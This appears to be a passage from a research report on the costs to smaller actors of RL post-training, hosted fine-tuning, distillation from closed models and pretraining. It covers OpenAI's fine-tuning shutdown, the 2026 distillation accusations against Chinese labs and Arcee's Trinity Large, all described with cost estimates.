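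where R is the share of answers the model gets right after C chip-hours, R₀ is the share at the start and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the number of chip-hours that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, C_mid is 2,000 and B is 1:

| Chip-hours | Score |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40% |
| 4,000 | 47% |
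| 8,000 | 52% |
| 16,000 | 56% |
| 32,000 | 58% |

The last doubling costs eight times as much as the first and adds 2 points instead of 7.

The team's largest run took 100,000 chip-hours, about as many as R1-Zero's, though the model was a tiny fraction of the size. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Such predictions let developers with little money stop an unpromising run early. But some methods that looked better in short runs levelled off at lower performance, so a group that can afford only short runs may choose a worse method.

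Technical know-how and a larger base model both raised the ceiling. Doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% at almost no cost, though this made little difference once the team had added its other improvements. Switching to a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, raised the ceiling much further. Scout overtook the small model's performance with a sixth of the small model's RL compute. A smaller actor that can afford to run a better base model can therefore avoid most of the cost of RL.

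In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared extra RL with letting a model reason for longer. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much RL raised the score on a mathematics test from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much reasoning raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concluded that a tenfold increase in RL improves performance about as much as a threefold increase in the length of the reasoning. These figures come from a few charts by one company, but they suggest that a smaller actor could make do with a tenth of the RL by letting its model write three times as many tokens per question. That would be affordable for someone with few questions but too expensive for a company with millions of users.

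RL was a bargain at first because it started so small. Ord calculates what each tenfold increase does to the total cost of training. The last column below adds the share of that total that would go into the raw base model:

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total, with pretraining as 1 | Increase in total | Share spent on the raw base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | | 99% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times | 91% |
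| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times | 50% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times | 9% |

In November 2025 Ord thought that Grok 4 had reached the third row and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to it. He expected RL to grow by another factor of 10 or 100 before further growth stopped being cheap. He assumed that methods would stay the same, so an improvement like the sixfold one xAI reported would delay that point. He also wrote before the rapid progress of 2026, and the leading companies have not shown how much of that progress came from RL.

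### Experiments, environments and experts

The price of one successful run doesn't include the runs that led to it. The 32-billion-weight coding model in *Correctness vs Efficiency* cost about $22,500 to train once, but the team trained it six times to compare settings, for a total of about $135,000. Khatri and colleagues' whole study took four times as much computing as their largest run. To make V3.2, DeepSeek first used large-scale RL to train a separate specialist model for each of six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. It then used the specialists to write training data for the final model, which it also trained with RL.

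Agents also need environments to practise in, such as a copy of a shop's booking system or a faulty program with tests. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2. xAI described a "massive data collection effort" to gather checkable problems in many fields besides mathematics and code. In fields such as law or medicine, a developer may have to pay experts to write the problems and the marking criteria, and chip-hours don't include their wages. Epoch AI thought a shortage of suitable problems could slow RL even for companies with enough chips.

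Generating environments automatically can be fairly cheap, however. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used about 3,500 chip-hours and $2,800 in API charges to generate environments and tasks, for a total of about $9,800. Training was the larger expense, taking 61,000 chip-hours, which would cost $122,000. Good tasks would be harder to generate in a field where no program can check the answer.

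### Why narrow tasks remain cheap

Training a model to do one thing well doesn't require RL on the scale of Grok 4. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports runs that trained models to use tools in about 50 hours on four A800 chips. Each run would cost $400, so an organisation with a million dollars could do hundreds of these runs and still have most of its money.

LoRA makes these runs easier to fit on modest hardware, and in RL its add-on can be tiny. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes training the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on two sets of mathematics problems. LoRA matched full training even at rank 1, the smallest possible. The result also held for a Qwen model of similar size on a larger, harder set.

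A small add-on can be enough for RL because RL gives the model very little information. When a model learns from a written example, it learns something from every token. In RL, it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, which is about one bit. The experiment on one of the problem sets used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so it supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 add-on for this model has about 3 million weights, which is more than enough to store that information.

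This scarcity of information also makes RL expensive, because the model has to generate many answers to learn a little. R1-Zero generated 5.3 million answers in training that cost $202,000. By the same reasoning, that training supplied about 5.3 million bits of information, or less than a megabyte. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's results, but the lab's own experiments used much smaller models. A reward that scores each step of an answer would carry more information and might need a larger add-on.

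LoRA cuts the cost of updating the model much more than the cost of generating answers. Full training can need about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments, puts LoRA's computation at about 67% of full training's. Training takes six operations per weight per token, and LoRA skips nearly all of the two that calculate corrections to the weights. Someone repeating R1-Zero's training with LoRA would therefore save on hardware but still have to pay to generate 5.3 million answers.

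### What a released reasoning model includes

RL adjusts the same weights that pretraining produced, so a developer that publishes a finished reasoning model also gives away the results of its RL. Scientific American reported 10.9 million downloads of R1 by September 2025, so the $294,000 comes to less than three cents per download. The people who downloaded it didn't need DeepSeek's test cases, its 512 chips or its experience of failed runs.

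Users can probably adapt a finished model without losing much of what its developer taught it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training and counted the questions each model had stopped or started getting right. Instruction-following models trained on small sets of reasoning examples forgot little but also gained little. Results with larger sets were mixed.

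The growth of RL therefore makes it more important to smaller actors that developers publish the RL-trained weights as well as the base model. If DeepSeek had published only R1's base model and its method, a company with a few million dollars could have repeated the RL. But if a developer spent as much on RL as on pretraining and published only the base model, an actor that couldn't afford the pretraining probably couldn't afford to repeat the RL either.

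Computation is only a rough guide to ability, and even a small amount of RL can account for most of a model's performance on a particular test. R1-Zero's training used less than 4% as many chip-hours as pretraining, yet it raised the score on competition mathematics fivefold. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that as post-training grows, the view that it only draws out what a base model already knows will probably hold only for light training. If so, a cheap fine-tune could not give a raw base model some of the abilities that heavier post-training would.

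An actor with only a raw base model could still avoid much of the RL through distillation. Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion weights, on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI estimates that the RL that followed took less than 0.01% as much computation as pretraining. Nvidia similarly trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on R1's answers, though it then used 140,000 chip-hours for RL.

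## 2023 to 2026: fine-tuning on a provider's servers and training on a closed model's outputs

A customer without a closed model's weights can still fine-tune it on the provider's servers, if the provider allows it, or distil it by training another model on its answers. The provider keeps the weights after hosted fine-tuning, whereas distillation gives the customer weights to keep but requires that they already have a model to train.

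### What the customer sends and what comes back

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads example requests with the answers the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. After training, the service returns the name of a new model. The customer uses that name in API requests, and OpenAI runs the model.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud and says its fine-tuning service trains a LoRA add-on. Customers choose the data and a few settings but can't use their own training method.

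In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer sends requests and a grader, which is a program or a set of marking instructions for another model. The service then uses the grader's scores for reinforcement learning. In one OpenAI example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half the score depends on whether the model gives the correct verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and half on GPT-4o's rating of its explanation from 0 to 1. If the explanation is rated 0.75, the answer scores 0.875 with a correct verdict and 0.375 with a wrong one.

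Microsoft (2026) illustrates the difference between supervised and reinforcement training with a question about the capital of France. In supervised training, the model learns to write the supplied answer, "Paris". In reinforcement training, only the grader receives that answer, and the model has to produce its own. Microsoft recommends reinforcement training for tasks with a clear right answer, such as choosing the correct tool, and supervised training or prompting for tone and style.

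### What the provider can refuse

The provider sees all the training data and can reject it. When it launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, OpenAI screened customers' files with its moderation system and with GPT-4, so that training would not undo the model's safety features. OpenAI also tests every fine-tuned model, according to its *Safety checks*. Microsoft checks the data before training and the model before the customer can use it. If the data fails, Microsoft tells the customer what type of harm it found and doesn't charge for the job.

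Some of OpenAI's customers complained that they got no such explanation. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer reported that the service had rejected harmless data as an "unsafe training file". Another objected to spending time and money on a dataset only to have it blocked a month later. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model failed after being retrained with the same settings on data that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had made a change to prevent this from happening again. These individual complaints don't show how often the checks go wrong, but a customer training downloaded weights would not have faced OpenAI's checks.

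### OpenAI's service from launch to closure

In August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Customers could already fine-tune older GPT-3 models. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* gives the price as $0.008 per thousand training tokens, so three passes over a file of 100,000 tokens cost $2.40. OpenAI suggested fine-tuning the model to always reply in German, produce a fixed format or match a company's tone. In early tests, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo matched or beat GPT-4 on some narrow tasks. OpenAI also promised not to train other models on customers' data.

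Much of the benefit of fine-tuning was commercial. Customers could send shorter prompts because the model had already learned instructions they would otherwise have to include in every request. OpenAI reported that the job site Indeed shortened its prompts by 80% this way, which helped it go from sending under a million personalised messages a month to about 20 million.

OpenAI later extended the service to newer models. By 2025, customers could use supervised training on the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement training on o4-mini, a small reasoning model. In May 2026 it began to close the service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable:

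| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for o4-mini and the versions customers trained from it |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can't train new models |

Because o4-mini was the only model that supported reinforcement training, that option effectively ended on its shutdown date, more than two months before the final deadline. Other fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models.

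OpenAI had already turned off the original GPT-3 models in January 2024 and offered replacements that customers could fine-tune. It then set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of those replacements too.

OpenAI told developers that prompting is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning for most purposes, because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an engineer, Laurie Voss, who agrees that most companies now work on the software around the model. But Voss says that a few companies, such as the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Devin, are training models more than ever, with their own specialists and chips.

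OpenAI's explanation fits the original uses well, since a good prompt can now set a language, a format or a tone. It is less convincing for reinforcement training, which can teach a model to make better decisions on a task that is hard to describe in a prompt.

Users had other objections. One user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired the base model. Another complained that the API no longer left room for machine learning experiments, and guessed that OpenAI was short of chips. A customer in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* thought the closure removed much of the reason to use OpenAI.

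The service had also fallen behind OpenAI's latest models. The newest models that ordinary customers could train dated from April 2025, making them almost 13 months old when the closure began. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were then only about four months behind the frontier, so a customer who wanted to train a strong model was probably already better off downloading an open-weight one.

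### What other companies offer

Other companies still sell hosted fine-tuning of closed models. In May 2026, Sawers reported that business customers could fine-tune Google's Gemini on Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's.

Microsoft was expanding its service for fine-tuning OpenAI's models shortly before OpenAI announced that it would close its own. In February 2026, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that existing customers could keep training both models and that hundreds of customers were using fine-tuned versions. In April, three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft began offering cheaper reinforcement training of o4-mini in 13 regions. A customer who loses access through one company may therefore be able to continue with another, although Microsoft can offer only the models that OpenAI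 lets it sell.

In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, including some too large for most customers' own hardware. The customer writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer, while Tinker does the heavy calculations on its own chips. One command calculates how the weights should change for a batch of examples, another applies the change, and others generate text or save the updated weights. The customer can combine these commands for supervised training, reinforcement learning or a new method.

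Tinker trains LoRA add-ons that customers can download. If Thinking Machines closed the service, customers could run their models elsewhere, but only because the base models are public.

### What a distiller can learn from an API

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. For example, a teacher completing the sentence "The bird on the roof is a" might give "pigeon" 60%, "crow" 30% and "gull" 10%. A student trained on these probabilities also learns that "crow" and "gull" are plausible. If the API returns only text, the student usually gets just "pigeon". Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes distillation through an API as a kind of synthetic data, in which the student trains on text the teacher wrote.

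The teacher's text can still be very useful, because the teacher can write solutions for the student to imitate, invent problems for it to practise on, or grade its answers during reinforcement learning. Solutions are most useful when they include the teacher's reasoning, but providers of closed models now hide or summarise most of that reasoning.

Providers also restrict what customers may do with their models' answers. OpenAI lets customers train one of its smaller models on a larger one's answers, but its terms forbid using those answers to develop competing models. Interconnects noted that US academics and developers of open models worried about such terms in 2022 and 2023, but said no company had taken action against a smaller developer.

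### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reported over 16 million exchanges, each a request and the model's answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, Moonshot for a fifth and DeepSeek for under 1%. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from technical records and, in some cases, from evidence that other companies had seen.

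Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

The reported numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, accuses seven Chinese companies and gives much larger totals:

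| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, agents, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Reasoning, grading, answers acceptable to Chinese censors |
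| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given | Coding agents, tool use |
| Zhipu | | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, grading, cleaning training data |
| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Coding, grading |

The seventh company, SenseTime, had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

These totals overstate how much text the companies trained on. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed back its answers without telling the customers. The two companies kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

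OpenAI made a similar accusation in a memo to the House Select Committee on China in February. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes the memo's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways". Google reported attempts to distil Gemini.

US government agencies went further in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the core of six companies' development strategy. It also argues that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data.

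Some details in this advisory are hard to accept. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek might have used it for a later version of V3, but not for the original R1.

### The companies' replies

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported the accusation against Alibaba, which had not answered a request for comment. It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who said distillation was common across the industry and Anthropic wanted to "kick away the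 ladder". Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal method, but accuses these companies of using fake accounts to do it without permission.

By September the dispute involved the US and Chinese governments. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

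### How much distillation explains

Anthropic's evidence shows that companies collected Claude's answers, but not how much those answers improved their models. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the answers, and none of the accused companies has published such a comparison. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells Claude and supports limits on chip exports to China. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, accepts that outsiders can't easily measure the benefit.

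Interconnects estimated how much data was involved in the February accusations. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, MiniMax and Moonshot together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 team's fine-tuning dataset had about 20 billion, so this was enough to make a real difference to post-training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total only 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and Interconnects expected them to have a negligible effect.

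The number of tokens is only a rough guide, however. The s1 team greatly improved a model's performance in mathematics with only 1,000 well-chosen examples. But DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model by 2026, so it had less to gain from such a small set.

The later accusations involve far more data. At the same length per exchange, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, compared with the 5.5 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3. Much of the Alibaba data could be repeated instructions or failed attempts, but the February argument that the amounts were small no longer applies to Alibaba.

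Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that fine-tuning on a frontier model's solutions, even good ones, is only the first step in improving a model at a new subject, such as research physics. The company then has to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so the company can't replace them with the frontier model's answers. Lambert concludes that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows.

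He also doubts that Anthropic's Fable 5 had any effect on Moonshot's Kimi K3, because the dates leave too little time. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3, but give no evidence for this in their summary of the case.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), also sceptical, argues that text from frontier models is a very efficient way to start a model reasoning, but that Chinese companies would not slow down much without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that losing access to this text would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies, which have their own data. But Alibaba has plenty of its own data, and according to Anthropic it ran the largest campaign. None of these writers has inside knowledge of the companies either.

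Both sides could be partly right. Distillation may save a company months of work on a particular skill but account for only a small part of what its model can do.

### Why the student model matters

All the companies Anthropic listed already had capable models to train. DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even 400 billion tokens of Claude's answers are under 3% of that, so a model trained on those answers has to get most of its knowledge from its own pretraining.

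When different student models are trained on the same teacher's data, the results depend heavily on the student. DeepSeek's six distilled models, for example, got very different mathematics scores after training on the same examples.

A weak student model may do worse when trained on a better teacher's outputs. In February 2025, Yuetai Li and colleagues at the University of Washington and other institutions fine-tuned students of many sizes on solutions to mathematics problems. Larger students gained from long, detailed reasoning and from stronger teachers, but students with 3 billion weights or fewer often did better with short solutions or a smaller teacher. Mixing long and short solutions helped these smaller students more than long solutions alone.

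Both size and pretraining affected these results. Small models trained heavily on mathematics handled long reasoning better than general models of the same size. So a developer can improve the result of distillation by choosing a student with the right pretraining, without using a larger one.

Developers also have to experiment to choose a teacher. Lambert reports that teams building open reasoning datasets have had trouble switching to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller model is often the best teacher. Interconnects adds that training on some teachers' answers unexpectedly makes a student worse. If an open-weight model is often as good a teacher as Claude, cutting off access to Claude would do less to stop distillation.

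A distilled model can sometimes outperform the model it was distilled from. Interconnects gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, a mid-sized model that for a time was better than the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of Sonnet's lead to distillation from Opus. But Anthropic had the weights of both models and could train Sonnet however it liked.

Open-weight models also offer a legal way to distil. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines pretrained its own model, Inkling, but began fine-tuning it on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The terms for GPT and Claude would have prohibited using their outputs this way. If Moonshot did train on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's capabilities may have reached an American competitor through a Chinese model.

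### How far black-box access can replace weights

For a company that wants a closed model to do a narrow job, black-box access can be a good substitute for weights. Prompting now covers many of the uses OpenAI first sold fine-tuning for, and hosted training covers some of the rest. If the company keeps its training examples and grader, it can reuse them with an open-weight model if it loses access to the closed one.

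Black-box access is a much worse substitute for weights when it comes to building a model. A university with a million of Claude's answers still needs a student model to train on them. If it downloads a strong open-weight model, it can start training the same day, although it would need Anthropic's permission to use the answers this way. Otherwise it would have to pretrain its own student, and the answers would save it only part of the later training.

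Losing the API would do less damage to someone who already has a strong student model. They could use an open-weight teacher, or have the student generate its own solutions and train it on the correct ones. Progress would be slower where closed models are well ahead or where no program can check the answers, but they could still improve the model.

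## 2024 to 2026: whether mid-resourced actors can pretrain their own models

An actor that can't get a suitable base model can try to train one. In 2025 Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up whose business had been customising other companies' models, decided to train its own and spent about $20 million. Its largest model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion weights, more than twice as many as GPT-3. Universities, non-profit laboratories and governments have also pretrained models, some for less. These models are usable but have generally trailed the best ones that anyone can download for free.

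### The computation behind a pretraining run

The rule of about six operations per weight per token also applies to mixture-of-experts models, but only the active weights count, meaning those that process a given token:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give the model 13 billion active weights and 17 trillion training tokens. The total is therefore

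6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴

If every token had used all 400 billion weights, the run would have taken about 31 times as much computation.

The Decoder reported that Arcee used 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips for 33 days, or about 1.6 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $3.2 million. The B300 was new and probably cost more to rent, but even at $5 per chip-hour the compute would cost about $8 million, well under half of the $20 million.

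Dividing the operations by the chip time gives about 230 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a tenth of the B300's rated maximum. The formula leaves out some of the work, so the true rate was higher. Still, the team had to search for a version of its software that ran well on the new hardware, and it turned off a faster 8-bit mode because training had become unstable.

The same formula works for other models, including A.X K1 and Apertus. A consortium led by the phone company SK Telecom built A.X K1 with South Korean government support. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of state-backed projects by the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that its pretraining took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 chips. Swiss public institutions trained Apertus using more than 10 million chip-hours of supercomputer time, according to Tech Policy Press.

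| Model | Active weights | Tokens | Operations | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 million |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 million |
| A.X K1 | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 to 2.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 million |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Over 10 million |

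The chips differ in speed, and the hours for Apertus may cover more than the final run of its largest version. All five models used less than a third of the computation that Davidson and colleagues cite for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used to make R1, is the best-known example of cheap pretraining. DeepSeek counted 2.79 million chip-hours for the final run, including the short later stages, and priced them at $2 each, for a total of about $5.6 million. That total excludes salaries and, according to the technical report, earlier research and experiments with the model's design and data. The $2 price assumes that a developer can rent a suitable cluster for exactly as long as needed. Buying 2,048 chips at, say, $30,000 each would cost about $61 million.

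DeepSeek's $5.6 million is roughly what it would cost to repeat the run with the recipe, data and staff already in place. Arcee's $20 million, which covered four models, is a better guide for a newcomer because it includes salaries, data, storage and operations as well as chips. Under DeepSeek's accounting, Trinity Large would have cost $3.2 million, less than a sixth of Arcee's total.

### Why Arcee stopped relying on other companies' models

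Mark McQuade founded Arcee in 2023 to adapt open models to large organisations' own data. He told Interconnects that the company had mostly used Llama and Mistral models. VentureBeat reported that Meta retreated from the frontier after Llama 4 had a mixed reception in April 2025, and the best open models increasingly came from China. Many of Arcee's American customers would not use Chinese models.

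Arcee therefore had plenty of expertise but no base model that its customers would accept. It had written MergeKit, a widely used program for merging models, and a distillation library. Lucas Atkins, its chief technology officer, said that 64 H100 chips had been enough for its post-training work. When Arcee introduced the first Trinity models in December 2025, *The Trinity Manifesto* described most American work on open models as "polishing other people's checkpoints", which had been Arcee's business too.

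Arcee AI had $30 million in the bank when it made the decision and spent 65% to 70% of its capital on the models, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026). It also largely stopped looking for revenue, because the same few researchers would have had to serve customers.

Arcee spent most of its money to get a better base model, which is close to a direct test of which input was scarcer. Alibaba's and DeepSeek's strong models were free to download, but Arcee needed one whose origin its customers would accept. A company whose customers didn't mind Chinese models would not have had this reason to pretrain. Arcee also had commercial motives. McQuade said that the customisation business had not been repeatable or sustainable, and that few American companies were competing to build open models.

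### Finding chips and data

Arcee's 64 chips would have needed almost three years to supply 1.6 million chip-hours, and they were slower than B300s. The company had never signed a contract for thousands of chips, and Atkins said it took quite a while to find a cluster. Arcee then scheduled everything else around the date the cluster would be available. Prime Intellect, a start-up that rents out computing power and trains its own models, managed the machines.

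Arcee also bought its training data from a company called DatologyAI, which prepared a collection of 20 trillion tokens. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion of them. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the project, mostly by rewriting web pages. The rewriting might turn an article into questions and answers or make an explanation clearer. Language models do this work, so even a model with entirely new weights can depend on earlier models. In post-training, Arcee used instructions written by what Sirovatka and colleagues call stronger teacher models.

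Thinking Machines similarly depended on another developer when it began fine-tuning Inkling on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Inkling's weights are independent of Moonshot's, but some of its behaviour may come from Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines is also a poor example of a mid-resourced actor, because it raised about $2 billion in 2025.

A team that can't pay a data company can download public training data, such as the collection the Allen Institute for AI published with Olmo 3. Lambert, who worked on Olmo and interviewed Arcee for Interconnects, thought the Olmo 3 data was probably slightly worse than what DatologyAI supplied, partly because it contains fewer tokens.

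### Collapsed experts and failed runs

Thirteen people at Arcee worked on the model every day. They spent about two months choosing a design, mainly by reading other laboratories' papers. They based their optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes, on a method Moonshot had used for Kimi, and their training software on TorchTitan, a free program. They worked up to the large model in stages, first training a model with 4.5 billion weights, then two mixture-of-experts models, Nano and Mini, with 6 and 26 billion. Much of the know-how came from published research, but the team still had to get the methods working on 2,048 chips at once.

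The first attempts failed. Most layers of Trinity Large contain 256 experts, and a router picks four of them for each token, along with one that is always active. If the router starts to favour a few experts, the others get too little practice to be useful. The team measured the imbalance as

(tokens sent to the busiest expert − average per expert) ÷ average per expert

If the average expert receives 1,000 tokens and the busiest receives 3,000, the result is 2. In the early runs this number stayed steady for a while, then suddenly climbed, and the model stopped improving. Atkins said the problem began after around a trillion tokens. Lowering the learning rate and making two other small changes only delayed it.

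Part of the problem may have been the method for spreading the work, which came from DeepSeek. It gives each expert a bonus that makes the router more likely to choose it. At every step it raises the bonus of underused experts and lowers that of overused ones, always by the same amount, so the bonuses never quite settle. Arcee made the adjustment depend on the size of the imbalance:

adjustment = λ × tanh(2 × (average load − this expert's load) ÷ average load)

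where λ is the largest adjustment allowed and tanh is a function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. An expert with twice the average load gets an adjustment of −0.96λ, while one that is 10% above average gets only −0.20λ. The method then smooths these adjustments over time.

Arcee added this method and five other changes, such as preventing the model from mixing up separate documents packed into the same training sequence. The next run stayed stable to the end. Sirovatka and colleagues had no time to test the changes separately, so they don't know which ones mattered.

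Atkins put the unstable period at about ten days. Renting 2,048 chips for that long costs about $1 million at $2 per chip-hour. Arcee could survive one such setback, but a laboratory with a total budget of $5 million might not survive two. Other groups can now copy all six changes for free, although a different design may fail in other ways.

### How Trinity Large compared with other models

Arcee released Trinity Large on 27 January 2026, about six months after deciding to build it. A team on this schedule has to guess what other developers will release before it finishes. Arcee's main target was the base version of GLM-4.5, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in July 2025. Sirovatka and colleagues report that Trinity's base model reached competitive scores with about 2.5 times fewer active weights. By the time Trinity came out, Z.ai had released GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7,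 which Atkins described as further post-training on the same base.

Arcee had used most of its time on the cluster for pretraining, so the first chat version, called Preview, had only light post-training. Its model page on Hugging Face, by Arcee AI, compares it with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which was then nine months old. The last column shows approximate scores that Atkins gave Interconnects for a reasoning version still in training:

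| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Trinity Large Preview | Unfinished reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 87.2 | |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 80.5 | 75.2 | 82 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 69.8 | 63.3 | 75 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 19.3 | 24.0 | Mid-80s |

Preview beat Maverick on two of the four tests. Its MMLU score was slightly above the 86.4% that GPT-4 reached in 2023, with about a fifteenth of GPT-4's estimated training computation. MMLU is an old test whose questions are widely available online, so this comparison exaggerates how far the computation needed to match GPT-4 had fallen, but the fall is still very large. The jump in mathematics came from reasoning training. Once Arcee had its own base model, it could return to the post-training it already knew how to do.

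The finished reasoning version came out in April 2026. Atkins called it "the strongest open model ever released outside of China" on many measures, which implies that Chinese models were better. Data Phoenix reported that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on two tests of customer-service agents, one for airlines and one for telecoms. Opus 4.6 was a leading closed model at the time, but the tests are narrow and Arcee ran the comparison itself.

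According to AI Engineer's *Local Models*, Arcee reported that its Preview model processed 3.37 trillion tokens in its first two months on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models.

By September 2026 Arcee was still behind. Dina reported McQuade as saying that the company was chasing GLM Flash, another Z.ai model. In August, Arcee had begun offering DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Inkling models through its API alongside Trinity, which suggests that a company that pretrains its own models can still find it worthwhile to sell access to other developers' models.

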